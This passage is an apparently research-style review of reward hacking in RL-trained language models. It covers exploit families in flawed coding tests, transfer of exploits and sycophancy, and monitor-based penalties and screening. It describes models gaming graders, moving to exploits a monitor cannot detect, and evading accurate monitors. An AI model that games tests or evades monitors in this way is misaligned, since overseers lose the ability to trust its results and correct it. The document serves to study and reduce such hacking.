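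Prime Intellect found a more complicated pattern in a set of writing tasks with a hidden bonus for using a certain word. The word spread fastest when the task was nearly impossible, but it also spread faster when the model had already mastered the task than when it could still improve. The bonus was added to the ordinary reward, so once every answer met the requirements, only the word could raise the score. In Lyu and colleagues' setting, a correct answer already earned the full reward, so an exploit could add nothing.

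A new rule can also backfire. Prime Intellect banned a letter in the bonus word, so a response that used the word could no longer get full marks. The word spread more, apparently because the ban also made the ordinary task harder. These were mostly single runs of a one-billion-parameter model, so the exact order of the conditions may not replicate. But *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* also reports that adding easier problems to training can reduce hacking.

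### Closing two exploits out of three

The closest experiment to the question of what a practised learner does next is the one in which Beigi and colleagues copied a coding model that had learned to exploit flawed tests. The model had 14 billion parameters, and they copied it after about 180 steps of training on programming-contest problems. They counted an answer as a hack if it scored at least 80% on the flawed tests and at most 10% on the complete ones. Each copy continued training under a different reward, and nothing told the model that the reward had changed:

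| Reward after the copying | Result |
|---|---|
| Flawed tests with one exploit family open (three copies) | That family supplied 85–91% of hacks after 60 steps |
| Complete tests | Hacks fell from 40% of answers to 3% |
| Complete tests for 80 steps, then the flawed ones | Hacks returned to 25% of answers in 22 steps |
| Random numbers | Hack-like answers fell to 4–7% |

In another copy, they closed all three families but kept the incomplete tests.

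Closing two of the three exploit families changed the kind of hacking more than the amount. In each copy, the family left open grew to 49–61% of all answers. If that family made up 85–91% of hacks, then 54–72% of all answers were hacks, compared with a plateau of about 65% in the original run, where all three families were open. The remaining 9–15% of hacks in each copy presumably used gaps outside the three known families or got past an incomplete patch.

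The Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts the growth in use of the exploit family left open, but the experiment doesn't test how the rule ranks exploits, because each copy of the model had only one known exploit left. Closing one family and leaving two open would have shown which of the two the model used more, and whether its earlier exploit rates could predict that.

Beigi and colleagues found a possible early sign of the next exploit. They regularly asked the model to explain how a given solution might pass the flawed tests without solving the problem. Its explanations of the exploit family that was still open improved 12 to 17 steps before it began using those exploits more.

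A model has less opportunity to replace a closed exploit with another once training has ended. It can still look for a new exploit within a single task, but it can't build up a habit from one task to the next. When *Reward Hacking Benchmark* tightened the environments in which it tested finished models, the rate of exploits fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the models still completed about 83% of tasks.

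### What remained under the complete tests

Hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. Similarly, animals usually need less training to regain an extinguished response than they needed to learn it. If extinction reduced a single associative strength to zero, the learner would have to relearn the response from the beginning.

The comparison with 164 steps probably exaggerates the effect. In the original run, most of the rise in hacking came in the last 60 steps. If that run ended near step 200, the last checkpoint that Beigi and colleagues analyse, the rise began around step 140 and took about 25 steps to reach 25%, roughly as long as the return took. The copy trained on complete tests still hacked in 3% of its answers, so hacking could return without the long wait for early successes. By the formula above, that 3% might be enough for a quick return.

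Beigi and colleagues propose instead that the model had learned a more general ability to identify what a grader checks and what it misses. To test this, they showed each copy the same hacked solutions and asked whether each solution was correct, whether limited tests would accept it, and why. The share of solutions for which the model answered all three questions well was 0.74 when they made the copies. It was still 0.71 after training on the complete tests and 0.73 in the copy with all three exploits closed. Random rewards lowered it towards 0.15, the level of an honest model.

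The complete tests had therefore changed what the model did much more than what it could explain. This resembles the comparator hypothesis, in which an animal keeps an association that it doesn't express. But explaining a hack supplied by someone else is easier than inventing one, and the solutions came from the kind of environment where the model had practised. Success with exploits that had never earned the model a reward would be better evidence of a general skill.

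### Do models get better at exploits they never practised?

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of coding problems with 26 types of exploit, each hinted at in the problem. The researchers fine-tuned models on examples of 13 types and tested them on the other 13. When told to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of the unfamiliar ones. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still used about 25%, but Qwen used fewer than 5%.

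Both models could therefore exploit flaws they had not trained on, but only GPT-OSS became much more likely to do so without being asked. Fine-tuning mostly made the models more reliable at exploits they could already find on request. With a few types, such as one involving substitute functions, they had some success only after fine-tuning, which looks more like discovery.

In a follow-up, EleutherAI found that GPT-OSS 20B's use of unfamiliar exploits rose from 0.03% of attempts at the first checkpoint to 61% at the last. At checkpoint 15, most reasoning traces that led to an exploit contained no word such as "cheat" or "bypass", and the exploits looked accidental. By checkpoint 44, five in six of these traces contained such a word. Chance and a general skill may both explain the exploits, but at different stages, with the model finding its first ones by accident and later looking for them.

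These models learned from examples that the researchers supplied, so they didn't have to find hacks through exploration. When EleutherAI used reinforcement learning alone to try to teach Qwen models to hack, the models learned very slowly, if at all.

Transfer also occurs between quite different kinds of hacking. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that training a model to game coding rewards raised its sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%, and training it on sycophancy raised its gaming of code from 4.2% to 28.3%. But detectors trained on one of these behaviours did only slightly better than chance on the other. If a single learned skill produced both behaviours, a detector for one should have worked better on the other. Perhaps the training instead strengthened the model's tendency to do whatever scores well.

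*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* tested transfer between four games, each with its own loophole, and describes the transfer as structured but limited. Several exploits lasted longer when a model had learned them through reinforcement learning than when it had copied them from another model. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave*, an account of the same study, makes the stronger claim that the exploits are general skills. It also notes that models found some exploits by chance, while other exploits earned rewards from the beginning.

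None of these studies closed an exploit that a model had practised and then offered it a new one. Researchers could extend Beigi and colleagues' design to do this by closing all three exploit families and opening a fourth. They would compare the practised model with a fresh one that tried the fourth exploit equally often at the start. If the practised model took it up faster, exploration alone couldn't explain the difference.

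The number of new exploits doesn't reliably show whether a model is discovering new kinds of exploits. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), models searched for loopholes in simulated rules while patches closed the ones they had found. The count kept rising over 100 rounds, but many of the later loopholes reworded an old mechanism to satisfy the latest patch. Patches that left the reward unchanged didn't stop this.

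An exploit can also stay hidden because a better one is available. In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (2026), developers trained an agent to find weaknesses in an ice-hockey game, and each of 20 runs with different random seeds settled on one of two shots. To find other exploits, the developers had to stop rewarding the ones they already knew. In *MiMo-V2.6*, developers likewise kept sending their hack agent back into the coding environments until it could find no more exploits.

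### Penalising, screening and prompting

Developers who can't close a loophole can try to stop the model from learning to exploit it. *Steering RL Training* compares ways to do this, using Qwen3-4B on coding problems where the model could replace the function that graded it. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of answers. It learned the exploit in every run without such a safeguard, usually within 80 to 100 steps, and afterwards used it 79% of the time.

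One remedy was to penalize every answer that a monitor flagged as a hack, with a penalty equal to the reward for a correct solution. Another was screening, which left flagged answers out of the update. When the monitor made no mistakes, hacking stayed at about zero with the penalty but rose to 0.9% with screening. Screening resembles deleting a cue, because it gives the model no reason to avoid the exploit. Answers that replaced the grader but also solved the problem were not screened out and kept their reward, so the model still replaced the grader more often as training went on.

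With less accurate monitors, a run usually either avoided the exploit or ended with the model hacking 40–60% of the time. Hacking passed 20% in four screened runs and one penalised run. The penalised run shows why a monitor that catches most hacks may not prevent hacking. If an undetected hack earns 1, a detected one earns 0, and the monitor misses one in ten, hacks earn 0.1 on average. Training will still strengthen them if the model's other answers earn less than that.

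A monitor's accuracy alone was a poor predictor of whether penalties based on it would prevent hacking. A monitor that read the model's internal activations was right about 80% of the time during training, and penalties based on it prevented hacking in all three runs. Penalties based on an artificially degraded monitor that was right 90% of the time failed in one of three runs.

The next proxy can also come from the monitor. In one run, the model's answers grew unusually long, and the language model serving as monitor was worse at judging long answers. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* found that models could learn to evade even highly accurate monitors. Monitors suppressed hacking better when they gave the model more to learn from, but models also evaded these monitors more often.

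*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) gives a simple example. A small model earned a bonus for using certain emphatic words, and a monitor could detect all but one of them. Without a penalty, the model often used both the undetectable word and a detectable one. With a penalty on detected words, it consistently used the undetectable one. This is growth of an existing proxy, since the model already used that word without the penalty. The paper's alternative to a penalty is to confine what the model learns about hacking to a part of the network that can be removed. In a coding experiment, the model used one kind of hack in up to 38% of attempts before the removal, and almost no hacks of any kind afterwards.

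Wu and Tang instead reduced the advantage of answers whose internal activations suggested a shortcut. This lowered the hacking rate from 99.9% to 24.9% in one model and from 78.9% to 15.1% in the other.

Inoculation prompting protected models inconsistently in *Steering RL Training*, and some runs learned the exploit almost completely. But in *Countdown-Code*, two models hacked nearly 100% of the time during training and almost never once the instruction was removed. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, a conference paper, studies similar remedies and adds a medical chat setting that partly rewards sycophancy. Its best interventions perform as well as models trained without a loophole, although results vary between runs.

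### Cues that prompt an action

A proxy in reinforcement learning can also be a cue that triggers an otherwise useful action. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on 500 factual questions, which usually called for a web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which called for a Python program. They added an irrelevant tag to the factual questions. After training, adding the tag to a mathematics problem raised the rate of unnecessary searches by up to 39 percentage points, depending on the tag and the test.

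They then varied how reliably one of the tags indicated a question that called for a search:

| Tagged training questions that called for a search | Extra searches on tagged mathematics problems, in points |
|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 |
| 90% | 12.1 |
| 80% | 11.7 |
| 70% | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 |
| 50% | 2.1 |

Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, we would expect a gradual decline, not a drop between 80% and 70%. Yang and colleagues tested one tag with one run at each level, and each run lasted only 30 steps, so the exact threshold may be due to chance. If the threshold is real, developers may not have to balance a cue completely to keep a model from using it, and they could exclude weakly correlated cues as candidates for the next proxy.

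But reliability wasn't enough. Tags on the mathematics problems didn't cause unnecessary use of Python, even when every problem had one. The model's accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but hardly changed on mathematics, so it had little successful use of Python to associate with a tag. The tag's meaning also mattered. When Yang and colleagues put tags that suggested programming on the factual questions, searches rose by at most 3.5 points. Pretraining apparently made some tags easier for the model to associate with searching than others.

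Reducing the reward by 0.5 for each tool call a judge considered unnecessary almost eliminated the effect of the tags without lowering accuracy. Each run had only one tag, so the runs don't show whether the model would have started using a second one.

### What the Rescorla-Wagner rule leaves out

The rule describes a learner that doesn't choose what it experiences. A blocked cue stays in every picture, so the learner can start relying on it as soon as trainers remove its rival. But a neglected exploit can vanish from a model's answers, as the higher-reward pattern did in one of Lyu and colleagues' runs. Closing the dominant exploit then won't bring it back unless the model happens to try it again. Long training on one exploit might therefore delay the next by making every alternative rarer. To test this, researchers could copy a model at several points in its training, close the same exploit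 in each copy, and compare how soon the next one appears.

The rule also cannot represent reasoning about the grader. In 11% of hacks at step 40, Beigi and colleagues' model acknowledged that its solution was wrong. At step 200 it did so in 74%, often adding that the tests would accept the solution anyway. A model that can work out what a test fails to check might produce a suitable exploit on its first attempt, without ever having been rewarded for it. This probably matters more in larger models. With the same training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model ended up hacking in 8% of its answers and scored poorly on questions about the grader, while the 14-billion-parameter model hacked in 65%.

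For such models, an exploit may appear too rarely in ordinary answers to measure, and that rarity may be a poor guide to whether the model will use it next. EleutherAI's results suggest also telling the model to look for exploits before training and recording what it finds. Fine-tuning mostly strengthened exploits that the models could already find when told to look, so the record would be a reasonable first list of candidates.
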